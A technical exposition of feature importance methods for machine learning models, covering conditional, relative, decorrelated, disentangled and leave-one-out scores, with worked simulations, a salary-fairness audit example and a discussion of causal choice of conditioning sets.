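The method forms the groups using the cut points that each tree has already learned. If a tree splits on severity at 3 and at 7, the method divides the left-over rows for that tree into three bands of severity and shuffles the complication rate within each band. With several features to condition on, the bands form a grid. In the experiments, the method conditioned only on features whose correlation with the shuffled one was at least 0.2. Strictly speaking, this is relative importance, but the result is the same if the omitted features add no information about the shuffled one.

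They tested the method on a linear target with twelve features of variance 1. The coefficients were 5, 5, 2 and 0 for x₁ to x₄, −5, −5, −2 and 0 for x₅ to x₈, and 0 for x₉ to x₁₂. The first four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the rest were independent. Over 500 simulated datasets, plain shuffling gave the correlated features much higher scores than their coefficients warranted. With the grid, x₁ and x₂ scored almost the same as x₅ and x₆. The scores of x₃ and x₄ fell but stayed above those of x₇ and x₈.

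Strobl and colleagues counted this as a success because the scores followed the coefficients more closely, but exact conditional scores should not follow them. The other features leave only about 0.13 of the variance of x₁ unexplained, so by the formula x₁ should score about 2 × 25 × 0.13 ≈ 6.6, against 50 for x₅. Near-equal scores suggest that the grid was too coarse to preserve the correlations fully. Plain shuffling gives the pattern they were looking for, equal scores for equal coefficients, when the model is linear and well fitted.

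They also applied the method to 310 short protein fragments, predicting whether each one binds to a target molecule from 13 chemical properties at each of eight positions (104 features). The features h2y8, flex8 and pol3 ranked 8th, 9th and 11th under plain shuffling, and 9th, 8th and 7th with the grid. This fits the theory, since h2y8 and flex8 are correlated with influential features and pol3 is not, but the shifts are small and the true ranking is unknown.

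### A range from marginal to fully conditional

Debeer and Strobl (2020) rewrote the method in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* and made the amount of conditioning adjustable. They describe a range from a *marginal* score, which ignores what the other features already contribute, to a *partial* score, which counts only what the feature adds to them.

Their example is a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If it can use only one test, it should pick the one more strongly associated with the disease, which is a marginal question. If doctors already use an established test and will keep it, the company should pick the new test that adds more to it, which is a partial question.

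A threshold *s* between 0 and 1 sets the position on this range. For each tree, the method tests whether the feature is associated with each of the others, and conditions on those where one minus the p-value exceeds *s*. At *s* = 1 it conditions on nothing, which is permutation importance, and at *s* = 0 it conditions on everything. The default is 0.95. Debeer and Strobl advise against going below 0.8, because in their simulations lower values shrank all the scores without changing their pattern. This makes sense because the extra features are mostly unrelated to the shuffled one. In one setting with 1,000 rows and *s* = 0, the grid was so fine that most cells held a single row, leaving nothing to shuffle in them.

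The threshold is an imprecise control because p-values shrink as data accumulate, so the same threshold gives a more conditional score on a larger dataset. An analyst who knows which tests the doctors already use would do better to condition on those tests directly than to select features by p-value. Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several thresholds to see how they change.

They also reran the twelve-feature simulation with different correlations and sample sizes. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 with 200 rows, x₁ and x₂ still scored above x₅ and x₆. With 1,000 rows, x₅ and x₆ scored higher, as the formula for the exact conditional score predicts.

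By then this line of research had become less critical of plain shuffling. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) argues that whether the higher scores of correlated features are useful depends on the application. They can help in genetics, because markers close together on a chromosome are correlated, and a cluster of high scores can point to the region that matters. A later letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, calls this behaviour "not outright wrong" and concedes that the name "conditional variable importance" may mislead.

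### Two features correlated at 0.9

A tutorial for mlr-org's R package xplainfi compares the two scores on simulated data. The target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. The feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect of its own on the target. The tutorial trains random forests of 100 trees on 1,000 rows and scores them on held-out rows by mean squared error. The table also gives the scores calculated from the formulas for a model that has learned the target exactly, assuming all features have variance 1.

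| Feature | Coefficient | Shuffled: forest | Shuffled: exact model | Redrawn: forest | Redrawn: exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4.76 | 8 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.69 | 2 | 1.59 | 2 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Shuffling x₂ leaves the x₁ column intact, so the model still receives every value in it. The tutorial is therefore wrong to attribute x₂'s score of 0.50 to lost information about x₁. A model that had learned 2x₁ + x₃ would give x₂ a score of exactly zero, however strongly x₁ and x₂ were correlated.

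x₂ gets this score because the forest uses it, as did the forest in Hooker and Mentch's smaller experiment. At each split, a tree can use only a random subset of the features, and when that subset includes x₂ but not x₁, x₂ is a good substitute. The forest behaves roughly like the linear model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, for which shuffling would give scores of 4.65 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂. This also explains why x₁ scores well below 8.

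Strobl and colleagues observed the same pattern by counting splits. When several features were available for the first split, their trees split on x₄ more often than on x₅, although x₄ has a coefficient of 0 and x₅ a coefficient of −5. On its own, x₄ is the better predictor because it closely tracks three features whose coefficients add up to 12.

Redrawing x₂ given x₁ reduces its score almost to zero, even though the forest still uses x₂ as much as before. With exact redrawing, the score would be zero on average for any model, because x₂ adds no information about the target once x₁ is known. The remaining 0.05 must come from chance or an imperfect sampler.

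The conditional score of x₁ is close to its theoretical value, but it has fallen almost to the score of x₃, whose coefficient is half as large.

### The trouble with near-duplicates

If the correlation in this example rises to 0.99, the exact conditional score of x₁ drops to 0.16, while x₂ stays at 0 and x₃ at 2. An analyst who ranks the features by these scores will conclude that only x₃ matters, although x₁ accounts for four fifths of the predictable variance. If x₁ and x₂ were exact copies, both would score zero.

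The problem also arises when features aren't copies of each other. In a variant of an example from *Disentangled Feature Importance*, x₂ is symmetric around zero, x₁ is its square, and the target equals x₁. Because x₂ determines x₁, x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known. Although x₂ can't be recovered from x₁, it adds only a sign, which doesn't affect the target. Both features therefore score zero, even though together they predict the target perfectly.

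Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this "correlation bias". They discuss the version of the score that refits the model, but the linear formula is the same except for the factor of 2. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also objects that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features.

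A low score is right for an analyst who will have the near-copy anyway, so whether the score is an underestimate depends on the question. In their later work, Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the zero is technically correct but worry that users will misread it.

Researchers have proposed several scores that don't vanish for duplicates. The table compares their exact values in the same example. The conditional and group scores are halved to put all the scores on the scale of explained variance. On this scale, x₁ and x₂ together account for 4, and x₃ scores 1 on every measure.

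| Measure | x₁, correlation 0.9 | x₂, correlation 0.9 | x₁, correlation 0.99 | x₂, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (halved) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both redrawn together (halved) | 4 for the pair | 4 for the pair | 4 for the pair | 4 for the pair |
| Decorrelated | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Disentangled | 2.38 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

### Scoring the duplicates as a group

The simplest remedy is to redraw x₁ and x₂ together, given the remaining features. The pair then scores 4 at any correlation. The proof for single features also applies to groups, so a non-zero score shows that the group adds information about the target beyond what all the features outside it provide. The analyst can use this score to judge whether she could drop the whole group, but not to choose which member to keep.

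She has to decide which features belong together. Sometimes this is clear from the subject matter, as with several readings from one instrument. Otherwise she can use a procedure from *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023). She starts with one feature, adds the feature most correlated with it, recomputes the score, and continues until all the features are in the group. For the optimal model, the score never falls as the group grows. A jump after adding a feature suggests that the model could use either of the two features in place of the other.

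Groups can also be correlated with each other, which creates the same problem between groups. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends shuffling whole groups when they are nearly unrelated, since that takes little computation, and refitting the model when they are not.

A group can also score low even when its members have large coefficients. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) simulates two features with opposing effects and finds that their joint importance falls towards zero as their correlation approaches one. This is correct for prediction, because if the target is x₁ − x₂ and the two features are nearly equal, the target is always close to zero.

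### Decorrelated importance

In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed computing the score as if the feature were independent of the others. They keep the feature's distribution, the joint distribution of the other features, and the true relation between the features and the target. In a linear model, the score is βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ), which doesn't depend on the correlations between features. In the example, x₁ scores 4 and x₂ scores 0.

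This measures how strongly the target's average depends on the feature when the feature varies freely. It suits a scientist who wants to know the form of the relationship, but it does not help in choosing which measurements to drop.

In a linear model, the decorrelated score is also exactly half the permutation score of the optimal model, and it brings back the extrapolation problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge this and suggest assuming that the feature enters the formula linearly, so that only its coefficient has to be estimated. Without an assumption like this, the estimates can be poor. In one of their 2023 simulations, the target was 5x₁ plus noise, a second feature was close to 3x₁², and the decorrelated score came out far too low.

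When features are exact copies of each other, the data cannot determine the score. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this an advantage, because an analyst who sees an infinitely wide confidence interval can tell that the question has no answer, whereas they could mistake a conditional score of zero for a finding.

By 2023 they were calling the removal of correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommended a simpler correction: dividing the refitting score by the feature's remaining variance. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient. For the redrawn x₁ in the tutorial, the same arithmetic gives 1.67 / (2 × 0.19) ≈ 4.4, close to the true value of 4. For near-duplicates, however, it divides one tiny estimate by another, so the result is very unstable.

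### Disentangled importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* divides the credit among correlated features instead. It first transforms the features into independent hidden variables. It then scores these variables, for which redrawing and shuffling are equivalent, and distributes each score among the original features according to how strongly they vary with that hidden variable.

For a linear target and normally distributed features with variance 1, the scores add up to the variance the features explain. In the example, x₁ and x₂ get 2.38 and 1.62 at a correlation of 0.9, and almost equal shares at 0.99. The score therefore measures how much of the predictable signal is present in a feature, whether or not other features carry it too. A company monitoring the inputs of a deployed model might want to know this, since a fault in any input that carries the signal could matter.

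The 1.62 is not evidence that x₂ influences the target or that a model needs it. The paper warns that a high score doesn't make a feature indispensable.

The scores also depend on the choice of hidden variables. As the correlation in the example approaches one, the formula behind the table gives each feature a score of 2. For exact copies, the paper also considers using the shared value itself as the hidden variable, which gives each copy the full 4. The paper acknowledges that different choices define different scores, and recommends that analysts report their choice. This makes the scores harder to compare between studies than conditional scores, which don't require such a choice.

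The paper's real-data example has 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 groups, and the target is whether the virus resists an antibody. The highest-scoring groups describe the antibody's binding site, the sites that vary with it, and the sugars attached nearby. These groups are strongly correlated, so several could have received low conditional scores for being redundant. The disentangled scores are more informative for a biologist asking where resistance shows up in the virus. A laboratory that wants to measure fewer sites would still need each group's conditional score.

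## Relative importance: redrawing a feature given a chosen set

A conditional score measures what a feature adds to all the other features in the table, which is often not what the analyst needs to know. The doctor with the expensive biomarker may care only about what it adds to the cheap blood panel. Permutation importance ignores the panel, while conditional importance accounts for the panel but also for every scan and test that many of her future patients won't have.

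König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, let the analyst choose. She picks a conditioning set G and redraws the feature so that it keeps its relation to the variables in G only. Let R stand for the rest of the model's features, those that are neither Xⱼ nor in G. The new value has to meet two conditions:

X̃ⱼ ~ P(Xⱼ | G) and X̃ⱼ ⊥ (Y, R) | G

The score, RFIⱼ(G), is the rise in risk, as before.

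Relative importance is the same as permutation importance when the chosen set G is empty, and the same as conditional importance when G contains all the other features. Most sets fall between these two. For example, if an analyst scores temperature in the bike rentals data given only the season, a winter day gets the temperature of some other winter day, even if that temperature is implausible for the day's humidity. G can also contain variables that aren't inputs to the model.

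"Relative importance" has an older meaning in regression, where it refers to shares of explained variance. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) compares ways of computing those shares.

### What a non-zero score implies

König and colleagues' first theorem draws two conclusions from a non-zero score, one about the data and one about the model:

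- Given G, the feature depends on the target, on the features in R, or on some combination of them.
- For at least some of the rows that the analyst evaluates, changing Xⱼ alone changes the prediction.

The first conclusion follows from the same argument as for conditional importance. If Xⱼ were independent of Y and R given G, redrawing it would leave the distribution of the rows unchanged, and the score would be zero. The second follows because the losses cannot change if no prediction changes.

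The doctor wants to know whether the biomarker is associated with the disease in the data, given the panel (question 3), but a positive score might only reflect the biomarker's association with the remaining features. In the earlier example, the model is x₁ − x₂, and the two features are identical and unrelated to the target. If she conditions on an unrelated third feature, x₁ still scores 2.

Ewald and colleagues give the extra condition that rules this out:

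Xⱼ ⊥ R | G, Y and RFIⱼ(G) ≠ 0 ⟹ Xⱼ and Y are dependent given G

For the doctor, this condition means that among patients with the same panel results and the same diagnosis, the biomarker carries no information about the other measurements. It fails if, say, the biomarker and a scan both reflect how far the disease has advanced. When G contains all the other features, R is empty and the condition holds automatically, so conditional importance did not need it. With a smaller G, the doctor can avoid the condition by training one model on the panel and another on the panel plus the biomarker, as the next section describes.

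A zero score is harder to interpret. Even for the optimal model under cross-entropy, Ewald and colleagues assume a further condition, Xⱼ ⊥ R | G, to conclude from a zero score that the feature and the target are independent given G.

### What a change in the score implies

The second theorem compares the score of Xⱼ given G with its score given both G and some added variables N. If the two scores differ, then Xⱼ and N are dependent given G.

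The proof is again by contraposition. If Xⱼ and N are independent given G, then P(Xⱼ | G, N) = P(Xⱼ | G). The analyst therefore draws Xⱼ from the same distribution whether conditioning on G alone or on both G and N, so the risk is the same.

This holds for every model, including models with interactions. In one example in mlr-org's tutorial, the target is 2x₁x₂ + x₃ plus noise, and x₁ scored 2.24 both when shuffled and when redrawn given x₂. These scores suggest that x₁ and x₂ are independent, in which case conditioning on one can't change the exact score of the other. The tutorial nevertheless says that once we condition on one, the other becomes "extremely important".

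For a linear model whose errors are pure noise, the derivation for permutation importance carries over:

RFIⱼ(G) = 2 × βⱼ² × E[Var(Xⱼ | G)]

Adding variables to G never increases the average remaining variance, so for such a model the score cannot rise as G grows. A bad model's score can rise. For example, the model that predicts x when the target is −x had a permutation score of −2, but its score is 0 when G contains an exact copy of the feature.

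### An audit for indirect influence

A model can treat people differently by race or age without having either as an input. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic example of redlining, where lenders excluded race from their decisions but used the zip code. In a segregated city the zip code is closely linked to race, so race influences the decisions indirectly, with the zip code as a *proxy*.

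To detect this, the auditor has to score the possible proxies, first without race in the conditioning set and then with it. Scoring race itself would not reveal it, because a feature that the model ignores scores zero for every conditioning set.

König and colleagues tried this on simulated data with four features, where each variable is the sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise:

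X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y and X₁ → X₄ → Y

Suppose an employer predicts salaries from four features. X₁ is age, X₂ is years of experience, X₃ is the result of a skills test, and X₄ is the number of years since the last degree. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄, 0.3 for X₃, and 0.5 for the target. A linear regression trained on 90,000 rows learned almost exactly x₃ + x₄, with coefficients of about zero for age and experience. The table shows the formula's scores for the model x₃ + x₄.

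| Conditioning set | Score of X₃ (test) | Score of X₄ (degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.18 | 4 |
| X₁ (age) | 2.18 | 2 |
| X₂ (experience) | 0.18 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.18 | 2 |

The variance of X₃, for instance, is 1 + 1 + 0.09 = 2.09. It falls to 1.09 once age is known and to 0.09 once experience is known, and the score is twice the remaining variance each time. Age and experience score zero in every row of the table.

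Permutation importance, in the first row, does not show that age is involved. Conditioning on age lowers both scores by 2, so about half of each feature's importance comes from variation it shares with age.

The auditor may accept some of this. The employer could argue that experience is a fair reason to pay more, even though older people tend to have more of it. König and colleagues call such a variable *resolving*. Similarly, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that the law may excuse the use of a proxy on grounds of business necessity.

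To control for experience, the auditor starts with X₂ in the conditioning set and then adds X₁. The test's score stays at 0.18, because once experience is known, the test result has no further link to age. The degree's score falls from 3 to 2, so experience does not explain all of its link to age, and the employer would have to justify using it on other grounds. Conditional importance would have given only the last row of the table, which does not show how much of either score was due to age.

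The estimates in König, Molnar and colleagues' conference slides show the same pattern but are often too low. The degree scores 2.0 given experience and 1.1 given both, while the exact values are 3 and 2. The regression's coefficients were almost exactly right, so the likely cause is that the sampler drew new values too close to the old ones.

With a different sampler, the estimate was too high instead of too low. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) changed the noise levels and added a fifth feature related to X₃. They estimated the importance of X₄ given X₁ at about 0.4, when the exact value is 0.18. They also trained a random forest on the data, in which X₁ and X₂ had positive permutation scores, unlike in the linear model. An auditor would therefore find that age influences the forest's predictions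 directly as well as indirectly.

### Splitting a score among its sources

The fall in a feature's score can itself be used as a measure. König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, treat the permutation score minus the relative score as the part of a feature's importance that the variables in G can explain. For the test result, age explains 2 and experience explains 4.

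These parts add up to 6, which is more than the test's score of 4.18. Age affects the test result only through experience, so the sum counts its contribution twice. König, Freiesleben and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on Shapley values, which adds the variables to the set in every order and averages how much each one lowers the score. With age and experience to add, age lowers the score by 2 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its share is 1. Experience lowers it by 4 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 4, the fall from conditioning on both.

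An auditor who asks whether age has any part in the test's importance needs the undivided 2, because the Shapley averaging gives half of it to experience. The Shapley version suits an auditor who must report a breakdown that adds up, but it takes much more computation.

### When the protected attribute cancels out

König and colleagues say that the fall in the scores shows an indirect influence. That is correct in their simulation but not in general, because the second theorem concerns only the link between the attribute and the feature and does not involve the prediction.

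Suppose the four features stay the same, but the target is now X₃ − X₄ plus noise, and the model has learned this exactly. X₃ and X₄ both contain X₁ once, so it cancels out, and the predictions are independent of age. Yet every number in the table stays the same, because the formula squares the coefficients. An auditor who relied on the falls in the scores would wrongly conclude that this model uses age indirectly.

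Relative importance can also miss a model's dependence on age. The overfitted model in the section on permutation importance has an input that is unrelated to the target. If that input is a copy of age, it scores zero whether or not age is in the conditioning set, so an auditor should also compare the model's predictions for different age groups.

Adler and colleagues' own method handles the cancellation correctly. They alter all the other features so that the protected attribute can't be predicted from them, while changing the data as little as possible, and then measure how much accuracy the unchanged model loses. For a numerical feature, they shift the values in each group so that all groups have the same distribution. In this example, with fine enough age bands, that amounts to subtracting X₁ from both X₃ and X₄. The mean squared error then rises by 4 if the target and the model are both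 X₃ + X₄, and doesn't rise if they are both X₃ − X₄.

This approach removes what the features reveal about age and keeps the rest. That is close to the reverse of relative importance, which redraws a feature given age and so preserves what the feature reveals about age. The approach also gives the protected attribute its own score, even if the model doesn't use it as an input. But a single score does not show which features carry the influence, and because the method alters one feature at a time, Adler and colleagues can't guarantee that it removes all of the influence. An auditor could use it to check for a problem, then use relative scores to look for the features responsible.

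### Extrapolation with small sets

Relative importance avoids impossible rows only if the conditioning set contains the features closely related to the one being redrawn. In the salary example, the test result normally stays close to experience, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the auditor redraws the test result given age alone, that standard deviation rises to 1.4, compared with 2.0 under plain shuffling. Many of the redrawn rows then describe people whose test results fit their age but not their experience.

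This doesn't affect the table, because a linear model that has learned the true formula predicts correctly everywhere. A random forest's poor predictions for such rows would add to the score, as they did for permutation importance. The second kind of dependence in the first theorem, between the feature and R, can produce a positive score in the same way.

Adding experience to the set removes the impossible rows but also changes the question, so the auditor who wants to know how the test relates to age alone cannot fix the extrapolation this way. She could use a model that extrapolates well, or check how far the altered rows are from the training data before trusting the score. König and colleagues see some benefit in small sets, because such sets show how the model behaves over a wider range of inputs, which matters for safety. The same defence applies to permutation importance, and it holds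 for questions about the model but not about the data.

### Variables that the model never had

The conditioning set can contain a variable that was missing when the model was trained. In König and colleagues' second simulation, this variable is C, and the relations are

X₁ → Y, C → X₂ → Y, C → X₃ and C → Y

Again, each variable is the sum of its direct causes plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for X₁, X₂ and C, and 0.5 for X₃ and Y. A linear regression trained on only X₁, X₂ and X₃ learned roughly x₁ + 1.17x₂ + 0.67x₃. X₃ has no effect on the target, but the model uses it as a substitute for C. The exact scores for the best linear model are as follows.

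| Feature | Shuffled | Redrawn given the other two features | Redrawn given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ | 5.44 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| X₃ | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0 |

Given C, X₃ scores zero, so all of its importance came from C. X₂ keeps a positive score because it also affects the target directly. X₁ is independent of C, so by the second theorem its score stays the same. Permutation and conditional importance are both positive for X₂ and X₃, so the analyst could not tell from either measure that X₃ matters only because of C.

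For the last column, the simple linear formula wrongly gives 2.72 for X₂ and 0.22 for X₃ because it assumes that the model's errors are uncorrelated with the redrawn values. This model estimates C from two noisy measurements, and its estimates are too close to C's average, so it predicts too little when C is high and too much when C is low. The covariance between its error and C is 1/6. The redrawn values also contain C, so the middle term in the derivation, 2βⱼE[e(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)], is no longer zero. It equals −2βⱼ/6, which is −0.39 for X₂ and −0.22 for X₃, and adding it gives 2.33 and 0.

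The zero also makes sense without the algebra. X₃ is a reading of C with some measurement error. Redrawing it given C produces a second reading that is just as accurate, and the model predicts equally well from either.

König, Freiesleben and colleagues give a medical version, also simulated. Past diagnoses of prostate cancer relied too much on PSA, a protein measured in the blood. To avoid this bias, an analyst leaves PSA out and trains a model on another biomarker and on how much each patient cycles. But cycling is associated with higher PSA, so the model uses it as a proxy for PSA. When König and colleagues split up the permutation score of cycling, PSA explained all of it, which suggests removing cycling from the model. Anyone with PSA readings for the test patients could find this out without retraining the model.

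### Choosing the set

For a question about prediction, the set should contain what the analyst will know anyway, such as the doctor's blood panel, or the influence she wants to set aside, such as age. In the tutorial's example, where x₁ and x₂ are correlated at 0.9, she needs only x₁ in the set to find that x₂ is redundant. x₂ scores 0.04 given x₁ and 0.05 given all the other features. The scores are close because the remaining features are unrelated to x₂.

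The choice is harder if she wants to interpret the score causally. Blesch and colleagues connect this choice to the problem of "good" and "bad" control variables in regression. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains that problem with causal diagrams. If Z is a common cause of X and Y, controlling for it removes an association that isn't causal, as with C and X₃ above. If X affects Y through Z, controlling for Z blocks the effect she wants to measure. If Z is a *collider*, a common effect of X and Y, controlling for it can create an association between two unrelated variables.

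Babies of smokers had a higher risk of dying than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relation was reversed. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this is because birth weight is a collider, meaning that it depends on both smoking and other risks, such as birth defects and malnutrition. If a baby is very light and the mother doesn't smoke, one of these other causes is more likely, and it may be more dangerous than smoking.

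Colliders can occur before X, so the common rule of controlling only for variables settled before X doesn't always avoid them. Suppose a researcher studies only pairs of friends to find out whether civic engagement spreads from one person to another. If altruism affects both whom people befriend and how engaged they are, friends' engagement may be associated even if neither has influenced the other.

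Blesch and colleagues suggest that users condition only on known confounders. This is sensible, but leaving a collider out of the conditioning set is not enough if the model uses it. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, let Z = X + Y, and train a model on X and Z to predict Y. The best model is z − x, which predicts Y exactly. If the analyst redraws X given Z, X scores 1 even though it is independent of Y. If she leaves Z out of the set, X scores 2, because the set only affects how she redraws X and the model still subtracts X from Z. If she trains the model without Z, the best prediction is a constant and X scores zero.

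The same applies to common causes. In another example from mlr-org's tutorial, a confounder affects both x₁ and the target. When the forest didn't have the confounder as an input, x₁ scored 3.84 under shuffling and 1.71 given a noisy measurement of the confounder. When the forest did have the confounder, x₁ scored 1.67 under shuffling and 0.54 given the confounder. The 0.54 is lower because it counts only the variation in x₁ that the confounder doesn't account for. It is no closer to the effect of x₁ than the 1.67 is, although the tutorial takes it to reveal the "true direct effect". In a linear model, both scores would be based on the same coefficient for x₁. To estimate the effect, including the confounder in the model matters more than including it in the conditioning set.

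Variables that the target affects are also a poor choice. Suppose the target is X plus noise of variance 1, and the model correctly predicts x. X then has a permutation score of 2. If the analyst conditions on a later measurement of the target with an error variance of 0.5, the score drops to 0.4, because the redrawn values of X carry information about the target from that measurement. König and colleagues' definition excludes the target itself from G, and the analyst should be just as wary of close copies of it.

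### Bike rentals given different sets

Blesch and colleagues measured the importance of hour and temperature in the hourly bike rentals data under several conditioning sets. They trained a random forest on two thirds of the 8,645 rows, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Temperature lost much of its importance when they conditioned on season alone, and lost more when they added hour. Hour became less important when they conditioned on temperature, and less important still when they added season.

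Blesch and colleagues attribute that last drop to season capturing typical temperatures and daylight hours. The second theorem gives a more exact reason. Season can change the score only if it is associated with the hour once the temperature is known. Every season has the same 24 hours, so season and hour are almost unrelated on their own, but they become associated given the temperature because temperature is a collider that depends on both. If it was 12 degrees and you learn that it was winter, the reading probably comes from the afternoon. Conditioning on a collider does no harm here, because the question is only what the hour adds for someone who knows the temperature and the season.

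Blesch and colleagues also found that the score of the hour rose when they conditioned only on whether it was a workday. They attribute the rise to an interaction, as people rent bikes at different times on workdays. The interaction is real, but workdays and other days have the same hours, so by the second theorem the exact score should hardly change. The rise may instead come from comparing a score from shuffling with one from their sampler. In mlr-org's tutorial, for example, scores for the strongest of several independent features varied between methods with a standard deviation of 19% of their mean, although the exact scores are equal.

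A fairer comparison would use the same sampler throughout, including for the empty set. This is practical with a sampler like theirs, which learns the features' joint distribution once and can then draw values given any subset. Knockoffs, the synthetic features that König and colleagues used, must be refitted for each set, and in Burk and colleagues' package they work only for conditional importance.

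## Refitting without a feature and averaging over subsets

Permutation, conditional and relative importance keep the fitted model and replace the feature's values. An analyst can instead delete the column and train again. The same learner then produces a new model f₋ⱼ from the other features, and the score is the rise in risk:

LOCOⱼ = R(f₋ⱼ) − R(f)

LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature). Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proposed the method under this name in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They train both models on half of the rows. For each row in the other half, they subtract the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's, then report the mean or median of these differences. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme errors, but it can miss a feature that matters on only a minority of rows.

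In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, only five of 500 features affected the target. They trained a lasso on 100 rows, and it kept those five and 12 irrelevant ones. They then retrained it without each of the 17 in turn. The median error rose clearly when they removed one of the five, but hardly changed when they removed one of the 12.

### Half of the conditional score

Deleting a column costs the model less than one might expect, because the other features can take over part of its work. Suppose the full model is linear and optimal under squared error, with error e on a row. The best model without Xⱼ fills the gap with mⱼ = E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ], the value that the other features predict for Xⱼ. Its error is

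e + βⱼ(Xⱼ − mⱼ)

Squaring this and averaging over the population gives a rise in risk of

LOCOⱼ = βⱼ² × E[Var(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)]

This is exactly half the conditional score, because redrawing adds error twice, as shuffling does, while filling in the average adds it once. The halved conditional scores in the earlier table of near-duplicates are therefore leave-one-out scores.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains how redrawing a feature differs from refitting without it, including for nonlinear models. Redrawing averages the *loss* over the values the feature could have taken. An optimal model without the feature in effect averages the *prediction* over those values, and the loss is computed once, on that average.

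Under squared error, the conditional score of every optimal model is twice its leave-one-out score, but under cross-entropy this ratio is not fixed. In the XOR example, the best model without one coin always predicts a probability of one half, so the leave-one-out score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the conditional score is infinite.

### Where refitting and redrawing disagree

Because real models aren't optimal, the leave-one-out and conditional scores can disagree about whether a feature matters. In the earlier example where X₂ and the target both equal the square of X₁, leaving out X₂ raises a linear learner's risk by about 0.09. The conditional score of X₂ is zero, because redrawing X₂ given X₁ returns the original value. Both scores are correct, since X₂ adds no information about the target once X₁ is known, but a linear model can't square X₁ and so predicts better with X₂.

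An overfitted model causes the opposite problem. If the model predicts x for an unrelated target, and x and the target both have variance 1, its risk is 2. Without the feature, the learner's best prediction is the average, which has a risk of 1. The leave-one-out score is therefore −1, whereas the conditional score is 0. The negative score is useful for improving the model, but it is not evidence that the feature and the target are associated.

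According to Ewald and colleagues, a non-zero leave-one-out score implies that the feature is associated with the target given all the others only if both the full and the reduced model are optimal under squared error or cross-entropy. Conditional importance doesn't need this condition, but it requires a sampler that redraws the feature from its distribution given the other features. Leave-one-out instead requires a second model that predicts the target from the other features. Ewald and colleagues leave open whether the feature's distribution or the target is easier to learn in practice.

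Refitting also adds randomness from training, since the score is the difference in performance between two separately trained models. For learners with a random component, Burk and colleagues recommend refitting several times per feature, which takes a long time when there are many features.

A refitted model is also a different model from the one in use. If x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and the model is ½x₁ + ½x₂, both leave-one-out scores are zero, because retraining moves all the weight to the remaining copy. Zero is the right score for a hospital deciding whether it can stop taking a measurement, but the wrong one for the bank's auditor, who is asking about an existing model that will not adapt when an input fails.

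### Groups, single features and chosen sets

Williamson and colleagues generalised the method from one feature to any group, as Ewald and colleagues explain. The analyst removes the group, retrains, and measures the rise in risk. If the group contains every feature, the retrained model is the best constant prediction, and the score is the difference in risk between that constant and the full model.

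The same idea works in the other direction. The analyst trains one model on a chosen set G and another on G plus the feature, and measures the fall in risk:

gainⱼ(G) = R(f_G) − R(f_{G ∪ j})

If G contains all the other features, this is leave-one-out. If G is empty, it is leave-one-in refitting (LOCI), which compares a model that uses only the one feature with a constant prediction. For a linear model under squared error, the gain over the constant is the squared correlation between the feature and the target times the variance of the target.

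These gains are the refitting counterparts of relative and permutation importance. Those two scores can be positive merely because a feature is linked with other features, but the gains avoid this weakness because neither of the models they compare uses the features outside G. If both models are optimal, a positive gain means that the expensive biomarker is associated with the disease given the blood panel. In the example with the model x₁ − x₂, where both features are unrelated to the target, each feature has a permutation score of 2 and a leave-one-in score of 0.

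The salary auditor in the previous section couldn't use this method, since retraining would replace the employer's model. Burk and colleagues consider leave-one-in "rarely useful in practice", because there are more direct ways to test whether two variables are associated. They think it is more useful to leave in a group of features chosen from subject knowledge.

Ewald and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data with five features. X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent, X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise, and X₄ is X₃ plus a little noise. The target is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise. Leave-one-in correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅. Permutation importance missed X₃, presumably because the models relied on X₄. For a linear model with interaction terms, permutation importance also flagged X₁ and X₂, because the model had learned 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which nearly cancels on real rows but not on permuted ones.

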